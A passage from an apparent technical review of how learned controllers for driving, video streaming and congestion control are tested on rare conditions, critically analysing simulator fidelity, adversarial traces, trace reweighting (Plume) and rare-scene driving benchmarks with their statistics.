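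O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is most useful when the traffic model is accurate, but they argue, fairly, that the method finds dangerous scenarios even when the model is inaccurate. They built the model from recordings of human drivers, so it contains no evidence about how people behave around automated cars. The measure of danger can also distort the results. They calculated time to collision from the centre of the car, and because a car is narrower than it is long, sideswipes scored as more dangerous than head-on or rear-end collisions and appeared often in the results.

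A simulator's learned components may also be unreliable in conditions missing from their training data. Innes and Ramamoorthy imitated the LiDAR detector with a statistical model fitted to 65,500 recorded detections. The model can estimate how often the detector misses a half-hidden car, but its estimates for heavy snow would be guesswork unless the recordings included snow. They also fixed the starting positions and the behaviour of the other vehicles, so their failure probabilities apply only to one traffic situation.

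A *learned world model* goes further and predicts how a whole scene will develop, including the paths of all vehicles and sometimes the camera images. Do and colleagues describe recent traffic simulators that learn vehicle interactions from driving data instead of relying on hand-written rules. This should make ordinary traffic more realistic. But the recordings, like the controller's training data, contain few crashes or floods. A world model may therefore leave out the conditions the tester wants to examine, and a controller trained on similar recordings may have the same gaps.

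Errors in the world model are a bigger problem in a failure search, because the search looks for anything that makes the controller fail, including those errors. If the model wrongly lets a car slide sideways into the next lane, an adversary will find and exploit that error. Keeping the adversary close to ordinary traffic helps only where the model represents ordinary traffic accurately.

The tester can check a simulator by comparing it with driving logs on events that are common enough to count, such as hard braking or a gap of less than a second. A simulator that produces half as much hard braking as the logs show is unlikely to be right about crashes, but one that matches the logs may still be wrong about them. The tester can also try to reproduce simulated failures on a test track or in an independent simulator. If the tester draws the failures in proportion to their weights and 30 out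 of 50 happen again, about 60% of the estimated failure probability is supported. This check removes false failures from the estimate but can't add real failures that the simulator never produced. To look for those, the tester has to start from real crashes and near misses and check whether the simulator can reproduce them.

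## What do tests of network controllers show?

Driving researchers rely on simulators partly because a failure on the road can kill someone. When a network controller fails, it usually makes a person wait, so researchers can test one on thousands of real users and compare the results with simulation.

### Choosing the bitrate of a video

The research platform Puffer streams live American television to anyone who visits its website. It splits the video into chunks of about two seconds and encodes each in ten versions, from about 0.2 to 5.5 megabits per second (Mbps). A buffer holds up to 15 seconds of downloaded video. Before choosing a version of the next chunk, the controller observes the buffer level, the download times of recent chunks, and the size and picture quality of each available version.

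Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in situ*, score each chunk as

quality − λ × |change in quality since the last chunk| − μ × stall time

where the stall time is the download time minus the video left in the buffer, or zero if the chunk arrives in time. They measure quality in decibels, typically 16 or 17, and set λ to 1 and μ to 100. If the buffer holds 3 seconds and a chunk takes 5 seconds to arrive, the video stalls for 2 seconds. The score then loses 200, about as much as the quality of twelve chunks adds.

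Stalls are rare and concentrated on slow links. In a 2019 trial on Puffer, only 3% of 458,801 streams had any stalls. Links with an average throughput below 6 Mbps made up 16% of viewing time but 82% of stalls, so they had about 24 times as much stalling per hour of viewing as faster links. Halving stalls on the slow links would remove 41% of the total, compared with 9% for the faster links.

Some of the stalls on slow links are probably unavoidable, so these figures alone don't show that training neglected such links.

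### Trained in simulation, tested on viewers

The 2019 trial randomly assigned viewers to one of five controllers without telling them which. The simplest, BBA, follows a hand-written rule that picks higher bitrates when the buffer is fuller. Two others use *model-predictive control* (MPC), which predicts download times from recent throughput and plans several chunks ahead. Pensieve is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. Fugu, designed by Yan and colleagues, keeps the MPC planner but predicts download times with a neural network trained on data from Puffer.

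| Controller | Time stalled | Average picture quality |
|---|---|---|
| RobustMPC (cautious version) | 0.10% | 16.2 dB |
| Fugu | 0.12% | 16.9 dB |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.5 dB |
| BBA | 0.19% | 16.8 dB |
| MPC | 0.25% | 16.8 dB |

Pensieve had outperformed BBA in its developers' simulations and in their tests on a few real networks. On Puffer, its picture quality was lower than BBA's, and the difference in stalls was within the margin of error. Pensieve did stall less on slow links, but its picture quality there was considerably lower. The comparison is slightly unfair to Pensieve because it maximises bitrate, while most of the other algorithms maximise picture quality, and Yan and colleagues could not adapt it to do the same.

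Fugu allows a cleaner test of the effect of training data. Yan and colleagues trained a second copy in an emulator, which runs the real streaming software over an artificial link and replays recorded broadband traces. With real viewers, this copy did far worse than every other controller. It had the same planner and neural network design as the original, so the training data must explain the difference. But rare conditions may not be the main reason, because the emulator also misrepresented ordinary links. For instance, it gave every link the same 40-millisecond delay.

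Fugu succeeds partly because it predicts a probability distribution over download times for each possible chunk, which lets it account for unlikely outcomes. Suppose that a large chunk has a 95% chance of arriving in 1 second and a 5% chance of taking 10, with 5 seconds in the buffer. The expected stall is 0.25 seconds, which lowers the score by 25 points, far more than the few decibels that the larger chunk could add. A planner that receives only the most likely time would predict no stall. When Yan and colleagues gave the planner a single best guess, the video stalled three to nine times as much. They had only 39 days' worth of viewing for that version, very little by their standards, but the effect is large.

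Those standards are hard to meet because a few very bad sessions can dominate the total time stalled. Even with 1.75 years of video per controller, the 95% interval for time stalled extended 10% to 17% on either side of the estimate. A year of video per controller would not be enough to detect a 20% difference. Earlier papers had claimed gains of between 3% and 25% based on traces or on live experiments lasting hours or days. Even a trial at Facebook with 30 million streams detected no change in stalls from a controller like Pensieve. In the final version of their study, after streaming 38.6 years of video, Yan and colleagues still found that sophisticated or learned controllers had difficulty beating the simple rule.

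### Which experience to rebalance

Patel and colleagues suspected that the mix of training traces was limiting learned controllers' performance. By the stricter definition given earlier, under 6.5% of their Puffer traces were slow. At that rate, at most about 2,600 of the 40,000 traces they used for training would be slow. They give the cut-off for a slow trace, the average bitrate of the highest-quality video, as 0.98 Mbps, which is hard to reconcile with the 5.5 Mbps in the 2019 study, so the unit may be wrong.

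Reinforcement learning already had a standard method for concentrating on difficult experience, called *prioritised experience replay*. Many algorithms store past *transitions*, each recording an observation, the controller's action, the reward and the next observation. Prioritised experience replay trains more often on the transitions whose outcomes differed most from the controller's predictions.

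Patel and colleagues compared replaying surprising transitions with a much cruder method, which split the traces into slow and fast and drew equally from both. Equal sampling gave the best results on slow traces and on all traces together, while replaying surprising transitions did not significantly improve results.

The likely reason is that replay changes what the controller learns from its experience but not which experience it gets. The store held transitions from just over 5,000 traces. With random sampling, at most about 325 of those would be slow, and replaying them a hundred times wouldn't show what would have happened if the controller had chosen a lower bitrate. With the equal split, about 2,500 would be slow, and the controller would have tried many more actions on them. Surprise is also a poor basis for choosing what to replay when the controller can't measure the link's capacity,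 because a download can be surprising by chance alone.

### How Plume works

Splitting traces by average speed requires someone to know that speed matters. Plume, the method that Patel and colleagues developed, looks for the relevant differences automatically:

1. *Describe the traces.* A program calculates 16 statistics for each trace, such as its average throughput, its slowest moments and how abruptly it changes.
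2. *Select features.* The program sorts the traces into a few clusters and trains decision trees to predict each trace's cluster from its statistics. It drops the statistics with the least *information gain*, which is how much knowing a statistic reduces uncertainty about the cluster. It then repeats the process with more clusters. This removes about 40% of the statistics.
3. *Cluster the traces.* A *Gaussian mixture model*, which represents the data as overlapping bell-shaped groups, forms the final clusters. The program tries several random starts for each number of clusters and keeps the number that separates the groups best, between 6 and 15 for video.
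4. *Reweight the clusters.* The static version gives each trace a weight of 1/f, where f is its cluster's share of the data, so training draws equally from every cluster. With ten clusters, one that holds 2% of the traces would supply 10% of the training.

The feature selection is somewhat circular because it keeps the statistics that best predict clusters made from those same statistics. It could therefore drop a statistic that matters a lot for stalls but little for the clustering.

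The reweighting is meant to equalise *reward-to-go* across clusters. Reward-to-go is the gap between the best possible return in a cluster and the controller's current return there. Patel and colleagues prove that equal sampling achieves this, but they assume that each cluster's gap is inversely proportional to how often training samples it, which is almost what they set out to prove. A cluster of easy links, for example, could have a small gap even if training rarely sampled it.

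A dynamic version of Plume estimates the gaps during training. It gives a cluster more weight if a separate neural network predicts its returns badly, and also if those returns are low. Weighting by low returns has the same weakness as training on the worst episodes, since a cluster of links on which no controller could do well will always have low returns.

To test the two versions, Patel and colleagues built TraceBench, a simplified streaming task with artificial traces that are either slow or fast and either steady or variable. They trained on mostly fast traces and tested on mostly slow ones, then did the reverse, then used a balanced mix for both. The dynamic version beat random sampling in all three cases. The static version did well when trained on mostly fast traces but fell behind the dynamic one in the other two cases. When the dynamic version used prediction error alone, it could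 do worse than random sampling, especially on slow traces, which is more evidence that prediction error is a poor basis for sampling.

Neither version gives the oversampled traces less weight to compensate for the oversampling. This omission matters less here than in the fast-action example, because a video controller can estimate the link's speed and learn to be cautious only on slow links.

### A year of live streaming

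Patel and colleagues also designed a new video controller, Gelato. Its inputs are the buffer, recent rewards, the stalls over the last 30 chunks, and the sizes and quality of the next five chunks in every version. They trained one copy of Gelato with random sampling and another with static Plume, and ran both on Puffer from October 2022 to October 2023. The other three controllers were BBA, a version of Fugu, and CausalSim, a hand-designed controller tuned in simulation. Together, the five controllers streamed 58.9 years of video.

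Gelato with Plume stalled 75% less than CausalSim, 78% less than Fugu and 81% less than BBA. Gelato with random sampling stalled 45% less than CausalSim. Rebalancing therefore reduced stalling from 55% to 25% of CausalSim's level, removing about 55% of the stalling that remained after the other improvements in Gelato's design.

Rebalancing with Plume added almost nothing to Gelato's advantage in average picture quality over CausalSim, which was 0.28 decibels with Plume and 0.27 without it. A test that reported only average quality would have missed nearly all of the benefit of rebalancing. Gelato with Plume also changed quality more from chunk to chunk than Fugu did, by an average of 0.77 decibels compared with 0.53.

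If the controllers shared the viewing equally, each streamed nearly 12 years of video, so chance differences between their viewers are very unlikely to explain a 55% difference in stalls. Luck in training may still have affected the results, because Patel and colleagues trained four copies from different random seeds and deployed the best. A developer who trains Gelato once should therefore expect a worse result than the live figures. The choice of seed may also have widened or narrowed the gap between the two versions. Plume also did better than random sampling in simulation, where the results are averages over all four copies, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

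The trial is close to the retraining test for neglect described earlier. It is good evidence that ordinary training had left avoidable stalls. It doesn't show which condition was neglected, though, because Plume changed the frequency of every cluster at once.

Gelato's reward may still penalize the longest stalls too lightly. To keep training stable, Patel and colleagues replace a reward of size r with √(r + 1) − 1 + 0.01r, keep its sign, and then clip it. Before clipping, the 200-point penalty for a 2-second stall becomes about 15 and the 2,000-point penalty for a 20-second stall becomes about 64, so a stall ten times as long counts only about four times as much.

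### Deciding how fast to send

Congestion control is the task of choosing how fast a computer sends data over a shared network. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, while sending too fast makes packets pile up in queues, which causes delay and eventually leads the network to drop some of them. The sender's only information about the network comes from the receiver's acknowledgements.

Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, trained a small neural network called Aurora for this task. At short intervals, Aurora raises or lowers its sending rate by a percentage. It observes three quantities over the last several intervals: how quickly latency is changing, the ratio of current latency to the lowest seen so far, and the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged. Its reward is

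10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction. Ten more packets per second therefore make up for an extra tenth of a second of latency, or for losing an extra 5% of packets.

Aurora trained in a simple simulator, and Jay and colleagues then tested it in an emulator over much wider ranges:

| Link property | Training range | Test range |
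|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | 1.2–6 Mbps | 1–128 Mbps |
| Latency | 50–500 ms | 1–512 ms |
| Queue size | 2–2,981 packets | 1–10,000 packets |
| Random packet loss | 0–5% | 0–8% |

Aurora used nearly all of the available bandwidth at every speed tested, even on links more than 20 times faster than any in its training. It also kept its throughput close to capacity at higher loss rates than the two controllers it was compared with did. A controller may still perform well outside its training range if its inputs resemble those it was trained on. Aurora's inputs are ratios and trends, so a fast link may produce much the same inputs as a slow one.

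Aurora performed poorly at a latency of 1 millisecond. Jay and colleagues explain that real packet processing adds about a millisecond of noise, which the training simulator lacked. That noise changes the latency ratio by about 2% on a 50-millisecond link but can double it on a 1-millisecond link, and Aurora probably responds as it would to a growing queue.

These tests changed one property at a time, starting from a standard link with no random loss and a 1,000-packet queue, so they could not reveal failures that require a combination of conditions, such as heavy loss and a tiny queue. Patel and colleagues later retrained Aurora and tested it on links where all four properties varied, again over wider ranges than in training. Plume significantly improved the results on these links too.

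Aurora's most serious weakness appears when it shares a link with other traffic, as Internet traffic normally does. It was trained with only one sender on each link. In *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024) ran several data flows on an 80 Mbps link and found that Aurora left no bandwidth for its competitors. They blame the reward, which favours throughput and ignores fairness. Training on more varied single-sender links would not have fixed this. Jay and colleagues had themselves warned that Aurora might treat other traffic unfairly.

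Not every learned controller does as well as Aurora on unfamiliar links. *DeepCC* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) tested Indigo, which also learns before deployment, and found that it kept delays low on one link but performed worse on another that did not match its training.

### An adversarial comparison

In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared learned and hand-designed congestion controllers under attack. Their adversary is a reinforcement learner that runs alongside the controller and learns to lower its *utilisation*, the share of available bandwidth it uses. A cautious controller can have low utilisation because it keeps queues short, so the adversary is also penalised whenever the queueing delay falls below the controller's normal level.

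The two learned controllers, Orca and Canopy, both build on conventional congestion control. Orca's neural network periodically adjusts the sending window of a hand-written algorithm, and Canopy adds formal verification to the training. The results therefore provide little evidence about a purely learned controller such as Aurora.

In the first experiment, the adversary falsified the controller's measurement of the shortest round-trip time, which is the time a packet and its acknowledgement take on an empty network. With errors of up to 5%, only BBR, a hand-designed controller from Google, lost more than one percentage point of utilisation. With errors of up to 50%, Canopy lost 2.6 points, Orca 7.7, the hand-designed Vegas 10.6 and BBR 14.7. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that errors that large aren't realistic, but the results show how heavily each controller depends on that measurement.

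In the second experiment, the adversary set the link's bandwidth between 1 and 96 Mbps and did not alter the measurements. An unrestricted adversary switched the bandwidth between the extremes, so Chen and colleagues limited the average change per step to 48 Mbps. This limit is still generous, since the bandwidth can change by about half its range at every step.

They trained one adversary against each of six controllers, kept the trace on which the controller did worst, and then ran all six controllers on all six traces. For comparison, they ran each controller on ten random traces with the same limits. The table gives utilisation in percent:

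| Controller | Random traces | Trace built against it | Trace built against Orca | Trace built against Canopy | Lowest on any of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca (learned) | 95.6 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 90.1 | 83.5 |
| Canopy (learned) | 89.7 | 82.7 | 87.7 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| Cubic | 94.5 | 86.8 | 95.4 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Vegas | 65.2 | 48.4 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 48.4 |
| Illinois | 98.7 | 83.6 | 95.8 | 83.3 | 80.3 |
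| LP | 85.6 | 75.4 | 90.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learned controllers are more robust than hand-designed ones, because their lowest results are 7 and 12 points below their random-trace averages, while those of the hand-designed controllers are 17 to 30 points below. This conclusion depends on which traces are counted. On the traces built specifically against them, Cubic, the hand-designed Linux default, lost 7.7 points and Orca, a learned controller, lost 10.1. Cubic looks worse overall only because traces built against other controllers lowered its results more than its own adversary's trace did. That adversary evidently did not find Cubic's worst case, so the other adversaries may have missed worse cases too.

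The drops are also too large because each is the difference between the average of ten unselected traces and one trace selected for its bad result. Even among ten random traces, the worst would show a drop from their average.

### Do hand-designed controllers fail on the same conditions?

The trace built against Orca is mainly a problem for Orca. Cubic used 95% of the bandwidth on it, with an average queueing delay of 51 milliseconds, while Orca used 85% with a delay of 62 milliseconds. Cubic's better results on both measures show that most of Orca's loss of utilisation was avoidable. However, every controller had much longer delays on this trace than on the random ones, so keeping delays short on it is hard for all of them.

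On the trace built against Canopy, Canopy lost 7 points of utilisation. Every hand-designed controller lost more, including Cubic, which lost 18 points, and LP, which lost 30. None of them exceeded 83.3% utilisation. Without these comparisons, a tester might suspect that a gap in training caused Canopy's drop. Orca did reach 90%, so Canopy probably had some room to improve.

Chen and colleagues investigated why Orca and Canopy coped better. They had expected the learned controllers to adjust their sending windows more smoothly, but on this trace the adjustments were far more abrupt. In the examples Chen and colleagues examined, Orca followed the bandwidth more closely than Cubic did.

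LP shows how a hand-written rule can fail. It is meant for background transfers, which should give way to other traffic, so it treats rising delay as a sign of congestion. In the trace built against it, the bandwidth repeatedly rises and falls. Each fall leaves some packets in the queue, and after several cycles the smoothed delay crosses LP's threshold. LP then cuts its window sharply and rebuilds it slowly, and the delay builds up again before the window has recovered. On the same trace, Orca used 93% of the bandwidth and LP used 75%. LP's low utilisation is partly a design choice, however, because it is meant to give way.

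*AdvNet* (2026) uses an adversary to search for network conditions that maximise the performance gap between a target protocol and a reference protocol. This steers the search away from conditions where both do badly. *AdvNet* found several issues in the hand-designed protocols of an operating-system kernel.

Slow links are also hard for hand-designed video controllers. In the 2019 trial, 82% of stalls across all five controllers occurred on slow links, and three of the five, BBA and the two MPC versions, had no learned part. Gelato with Plume later stalled 81% less than BBA overall, so a condition that is hard for every existing controller can still leave a lot of room for a better one.

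Retraining gives some idea of how much of Orca's weakness came from its training data. Chen and colleagues continued training Orca with adversarial traces making up 20% of the mix. On the trace built against Orca, utilisation rose from 85.5% to 91.7% and delay fell slightly. The researchers don't say whether that trace was also in the training mix, so the gain might not extend to new traces.

It is also uncertain how much retraining reduces performance in ordinary conditions. The main results put utilisation on random traces at 94.7% after retraining, down from 95.6%, but an appendix gives 90.8% for the same training mix. When 80% of the retraining traces were adversarial, utilisation on random traces fell to 34%. When all of them were adversarial, Orca got worse even on the adversarial test, with utilisation of 57%. A mix with 10% adversarial traces also did worse than no retraining on both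 tests, which suggests that the results vary a lot between training runs.

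## What do driving benchmarks built from rare scenarios show?

A driving benchmark is a fixed set of scenes with a scoring rule, which lets teams compare controllers on the same cases. Established benchmarks mainly cover ordinary driving, and the best controllers now get close to the maximum score on several of them, so researchers have begun building benchmarks from rare scenes. Controllers usually do much worse on these, though rarity isn't always the reason. Some results by category also come from only a handful of scenes.

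### Finding the scenes

In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from the driving logs of Waymo, the robotaxi company. It is meant for end-to-end controllers, which turn camera images directly into a path. They used hand-written rules and a language model to search the logs for ten kinds of scene, such as construction, cut-ins and debris on the road. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of logs, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept 30% of those, or about 0.03% of the original miles.

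The claim that the benchmark's scenes occur less than 0.03% of the time is based on their share of miles, with all the categories combined. That share depends on how many rare scenes the search found. If it missed half of them, the true share would be twice as high. Some of the criteria, such as merging on a motorway, don't sound rare. The published dataset has 4,021 segments. Xu and colleagues put the total at about 12 hours, but 4,021 segments of 20 seconds come to 22.3 hours.

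Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, collected 20,000 clips from the logs of Motional, another developer of self-driving cars:

1. They cut the logs into 30-second clips.
2. A vision-language model watched the front-camera video and gave each clip a score from 1 (ordinary driving) to 10 (highly challenging or rare).
3. Experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 82% of them.
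4. The experts marked the moment when the car had to make a decision. The ten seconds before and after it became the final clip.

An unusual object counts only if it changes how the car drives, such as a sofa in the lane that makes the car brake or steer around it. This rule excludes scenes that only look odd, such as a sofa on the pavement. It also excludes scenes where the car should carry on, such as a plastic bag drifting across the road, so the benchmark can't test whether a controller brakes for no reason.

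The scale does not distinguish "challenging" from "rare", so a high score could mean that a scene's conditions are neglected or just that they are hard. The experts saw only clips that scored at least 5, so the 82% does not measure how many rare scenes the model missed.

Automatic searches for rare scenarios can return many unsuitable ones. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduces interPlan, a benchmark based on nuPlan, a simulator and large dataset of fleet driving. Of 51 scenarios mined from an existing nuPlan test set, the paper classifies 13 as basic driving, 13 as starting in an unsafe position, eight as containing unsafe behaviour by the simulated traffic and seven as having noisy object data. interPlan instead adds difficulties to nuPlan scenes. It has 80 scenarios, ten for each of eight types, including accidents, jaywalkers and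 construction zones.

The last step is to hold out a test set. Waymo reserves 1,505 segments, hides the final eight seconds of each, and includes cities that don't appear in the training data. Motional keeps 1,000 clips private. A public test set is easier to use, but developers can tune their controllers to it, even without meaning to.

### How raters score a path

The usual open-loop measure is the average distance between the controller's path and the recorded driver's. It works badly when several paths are reasonable, as when a car can pass an obstacle on either side. Xu and colleagues propose the *rater feedback score* instead. For each segment, people choose three possible five-second paths and rate each from 0 to 10, starting at 10 and deducting 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency.

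The score then depends on how close the controller's path comes to a rated one. Let a be the distance between the two along the direction of travel, and b the distance sideways. With A and B as the permitted distances, the controller gets

rating × 0.1^max(max(a/A, b/B) − 1, 0)

At speeds of 11 metres per second or more, A is 4 metres and B is 1 metre for the point three seconds ahead. At five seconds, they increase to 7.2 and 1.8 metres. Both are half as large at very low speeds. The calculation uses the rated path that gives the highest score, averages the results at three and five seconds, and raises any score below 4 to 4.

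For example, suppose the best path has a rating of 10 and the others are far away. If the controller is 1.5 metres to the side of the best path at three seconds, it scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2. If it is back within the permitted distance at five seconds, it scores 10, and the average is 6.6.

The floor of 4 makes severe failures look mild. In one published example, all three rated paths turn left and the controller turns right, yet it still earns 4. An average of 8 could therefore come from a controller that earns 8 in every scene or from one that earns 10 in two thirds of the scenes and 4 in the rest. The deductions are also lenient, because if applied literally they would give a path with one safety violation an 8, which is above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe path. Presumably raters deduct more for a crash.

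Among the methods with detailed reports in the 2025 results, Poutine, which builds on a vision-language model, scored highest:

| Method | Rater feedback score |
|---|---|
| Poutine | 7.986 |
| UniPlan | 7.779 |
| HMVLM | 7.736 |
| DiffusionLTF | 7.717 |
| AutoVLA | 7.556 |
| Swin-Trajectory | 7.543 |

Since scores run from 4 to 10, the 95% margin of error on an average over 1,505 independent segments is at most 0.15. Poutine's lead is probably real, but the order of the next three methods could easily be due to chance. Poutine trained with the rater feedback score as its reward, while AutoVLA trained on distance from the recorded path. Xu and colleagues consider this the main reason reinforcement learning helped Poutine more than AutoVLA. Training on the score is fair, but part of Poutine's lead may reflect a better fit to the raters' preferences.

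### What an open-loop score cannot show

Xu and colleagues chose an open-loop test because realistic camera simulation requires too many resources. Like any open-loop test, it can't show whether other drivers would have reacted, or whether the controller would have recovered from a small mistake.

A good score may not show that the controller noticed the hazard. Raters are instructed to pick a moment when the recorded car has already started to act, and the controller receives the car's recent speed and acceleration. If the recorded driver has begun to brake, the controller can earn a good score by continuing to brake. In a closed-loop test, it would have to start braking by itself.

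The choice of formula matters as well. Motional's benchmark is also open-loop, and Huang and colleagues calculate its score as

collision × drivable area × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × human-likeness)

where each part runs from 0 to 1 and human-likeness means closeness to the recorded driver's path. Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that had not trained on these clips, scored 50.5 out of 100, and DiffusionDrive, which had, scored 57.9. Yet their collision scores were practically the same, at 90.3 and 90.2. DiffusionDrive led mainly on human-likeness, by 52.0 to 33.8. Most of the gap, then, concerns resemblance to Motional's drivers, who may have had several good options.

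### HiDrive

In *HiDrive*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 330 routes of about 150 metres for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and tested ten end-to-end controllers on them in closed loop. The routes cover 30 abilities in three sets. The Basic set includes merging and overtaking. The Hard set tests legal and social judgement, such as slowing down for a puddle next to pedestrians. The Thorny set contains situations where rules conflict, such as having to decide whether to cross a red light to let an ambulance through.

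The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a legal score and an ethics score. Hitting a pedestrian halves the legal score, or multiplies it by 0.6 if the car braked just before. So a car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route scores at least as well as one that stops safely halfway. Knox and colleagues found the same weak penalties for collisions in training rewards.

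The table shows five of the ten controllers:

| Controller | Basic | Hard | Thorny | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowVal | 42.6 | 56.8 | 47.9 | 46.6 |
| SimLingo | 39.1 | 50.4 | 43.8 | 42.3 |
| ORION | 34.4 | 43.8 | 40.5 | 37.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | 30.8 | 41.3 | 38.1 | 34.2 |
| TCP | 18.5 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 18.4 |

Nine of the ten controllers did worst on the Basic set. Xia and colleagues explain that a mistake in a basic manoeuvre often ends in a crash or a standstill, which cuts the route short, while a car that splashes pedestrians loses a few points and drives on. The labels, which describe how much judgement a scene should require, don't predict where controllers fail.

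The overall averages imply that the Basic set has roughly 210 routes, the Hard set 75 and the Thorny set 45. With 45 routes, the 95% margin of error on an average can be as large as 15 points, so the Thorny results don't differ clearly from the others. Nine controllers show the same pattern, but they all drove the same routes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Each ability is tested on an average of 11 routes, too few for a useful separate score.

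KnowVal's 4.3-point lead over SimLingo also deserves some caution, because the margin of error on each overall score can be as large as 5 points and three of KnowVal's developers also built the benchmark.

### Work zones

The work-zone test by Ghosh and colleagues has far more scenes (2,201). It included learned planners, rule-based planners, and a hybrid version of the learned planner Pluto that adds a rule-based safety check.

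| Planner | Score | Scenes with a collision | Score without moving traffic | Score if every mapped lane is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF (learned) | 17.7 | 4.3% | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 24.0 | 51.8% | 32.2 | 30.9 |
| Pluto (learned) | 32.7 | 10.5% | 31.0 | 43.0 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 53.0 | 2.2% | 56.4 | 57.4 |
| Pluto (hybrid) | 57.5 | 4.7% | 62.2 | 68.8 |

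If the scenes are independent, the 95% interval for the collision rate is about 50% to 54% for Diffusion Planner and 3.5% to 5.2% for PlanTF. But PlanTF avoids collisions largely by hardly moving, which is why it has the lowest score.

Removing all moving traffic helped most planners only a little, so Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the layout of the work zones is the main difficulty. The last column supports this conclusion. The standard test allows only lanes close to the human driver's route, because cones often close the others. When the test allowed every mapped lane, all the planners improved, and both versions of Pluto gained more than ten points. Pluto receives lane centre lines as input, which probably helps it on ordinary roads and misleads it when cones direct traffic elsewhere. Some of the gain may also come from open lanes that the human driver didn't use.

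### A collision rate from 18 scenes

*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a shortage of multi-camera training data for rare events. Many dashcam videos show such events, but only from a single front camera, and many end-to-end controllers need several views. OpenLongTail estimates how the car moved and generates the missing side and rear views. To test whether the generated views are useful, Liu and colleagues trained a driving model, Alpamayo R1, on different mixtures of data and ran each version in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves through a reconstructed scene.

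The paper mentions 53 events with two runs each, but its percentages and averages fit only 18 scenes, or a multiple of 18 in the same proportions. There would be eight complex intersections, two scenes with cyclists, six with uncommon vehicles and two work zones. The untrained model apparently has one intersection fewer. On that reading, the collisions are:

| Additional training | Intersections | Cyclists | Uncommon vehicles | Work zones | All scenes | 95% interval |
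|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 7 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 2 | 10 of 17 | 33–82% |
| 10,000 ordinary drives | 2 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 18 | 1–35% |
| Ordinary drives and rare NVIDIA scenes, generated views | 0 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 18 | 0–19% |
| The same plus rare Waymo scenes, generated views | 1 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 18 | 0.1–27% |

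The reported collision rate of 12.5% at intersections reflects a collision in one of eight scenes, with a confidence interval from 0.3% to 53%. The 0.0% rate for cyclists is based on two scenes and is consistent with a true rate as high as 84%. Running the same scene again adds little information if it usually ends the same way.

Liu and colleagues emphasise that training with generated rare scenes raised the average simulator score from 0.534 to 0.748 and eliminated collisions. Training on ordinary drives alone raised the score to 0.716, about 85% of that improvement, and reduced collisions from ten to two. One possible reason is that any additional training helps the model adapt to the cameras and the simulator. The rare scenes may have prevented the last two collisions, but if both versions were equally likely to crash, there would still be about a one in four chance that both collisions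 would happen to the version trained on ordinary drives.

The experiment does support the more modest claim that training with generated views worked nearly as well as training with real ones. Training with real views gave a score of 0.764 and also no collisions. With so few scenes, the experiment could have missed a small difference between the two.

### The same controllers on ordinary driving

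A low score on rare scenes means more if the same controller does well on ordinary ones. Xia and colleagues point out that the best published score on Bench2Drive, an older CARLA benchmark, is 89.2, while no controller scored above 46.6 on HiDrive. However, the controller that scored 89.2 isn't among the ten they tested.

The drop would be hard to interpret even if the controllers were the same. All ten controllers were trained on Bench2Drive, while HiDrive uses a newer version of the simulator with different lighting, textures and objects, and penalises more kinds of mistake. The low scores on the Basic set, which includes turning at traffic lights and keeping a reasonable speed, suggest that rarity doesn't fully explain the drop. Running the ordinary Bench2Drive routes in the new simulator would show how much of the drop comes from the graphics.

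Huang and colleagues provide a better comparison by training their own controller, nuVLA, on either their rare clips or NAVSIM, a benchmark drawn from nuPlan's fleet driving, and testing it on both. They also trained some versions on written reasoning labels, which describe the scene, explain the driver's decision and assess alternatives.

| Training | Score on NAVSIM | Score on nuReasoning |
|---|---|---|
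| NAVSIM | 82.0 | 52.6 |
| nuReasoning, paths only | – | 65.0 |
| nuReasoning, paths and reasoning labels | 72.7 | 73.1 |

The two benchmarks use different scoring formulas, so only scores in the same column are comparable. On the rare clips, the controller trained on NAVSIM scored 12 points lower than the one trained on rare clips with paths alone, a gap well outside the margin of error for 1,000 test clips. But on NAVSIM, the controller trained on rare clips scored 9 points lower than the one trained on NAVSIM, even with the extra labels. One would expect losses in both directions if the datasets simply differ, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that sensors and scoring may contribute.

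The cleanest comparison would change only one thing about a scene, and benchmarks in the style of interPlan make this possible. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) explains that each scenario's label combines the name of an original nuPlan scene with a code for the changes. A tester can therefore run a planner on the same scene with and without a broken-down car, using the same map, simulator and scoring rule. The difference in score measures how the broken-down car affects that planner.

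The planners tested on interPlan were trained on nuPlan and received no further training, so the added difficulties were new to them. But ten scenarios per type are too few for fine distinctions. A planner that fails in five of ten construction zones has a 95% interval of 19% to 81% for its failure rate. *World Models as Adversaries* defines its own variant, InterPlan-LongTail, and reports it separately from the official scores, which is sensible because a different selection of scenes can change the result.

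### Better handling or familiar scenes?

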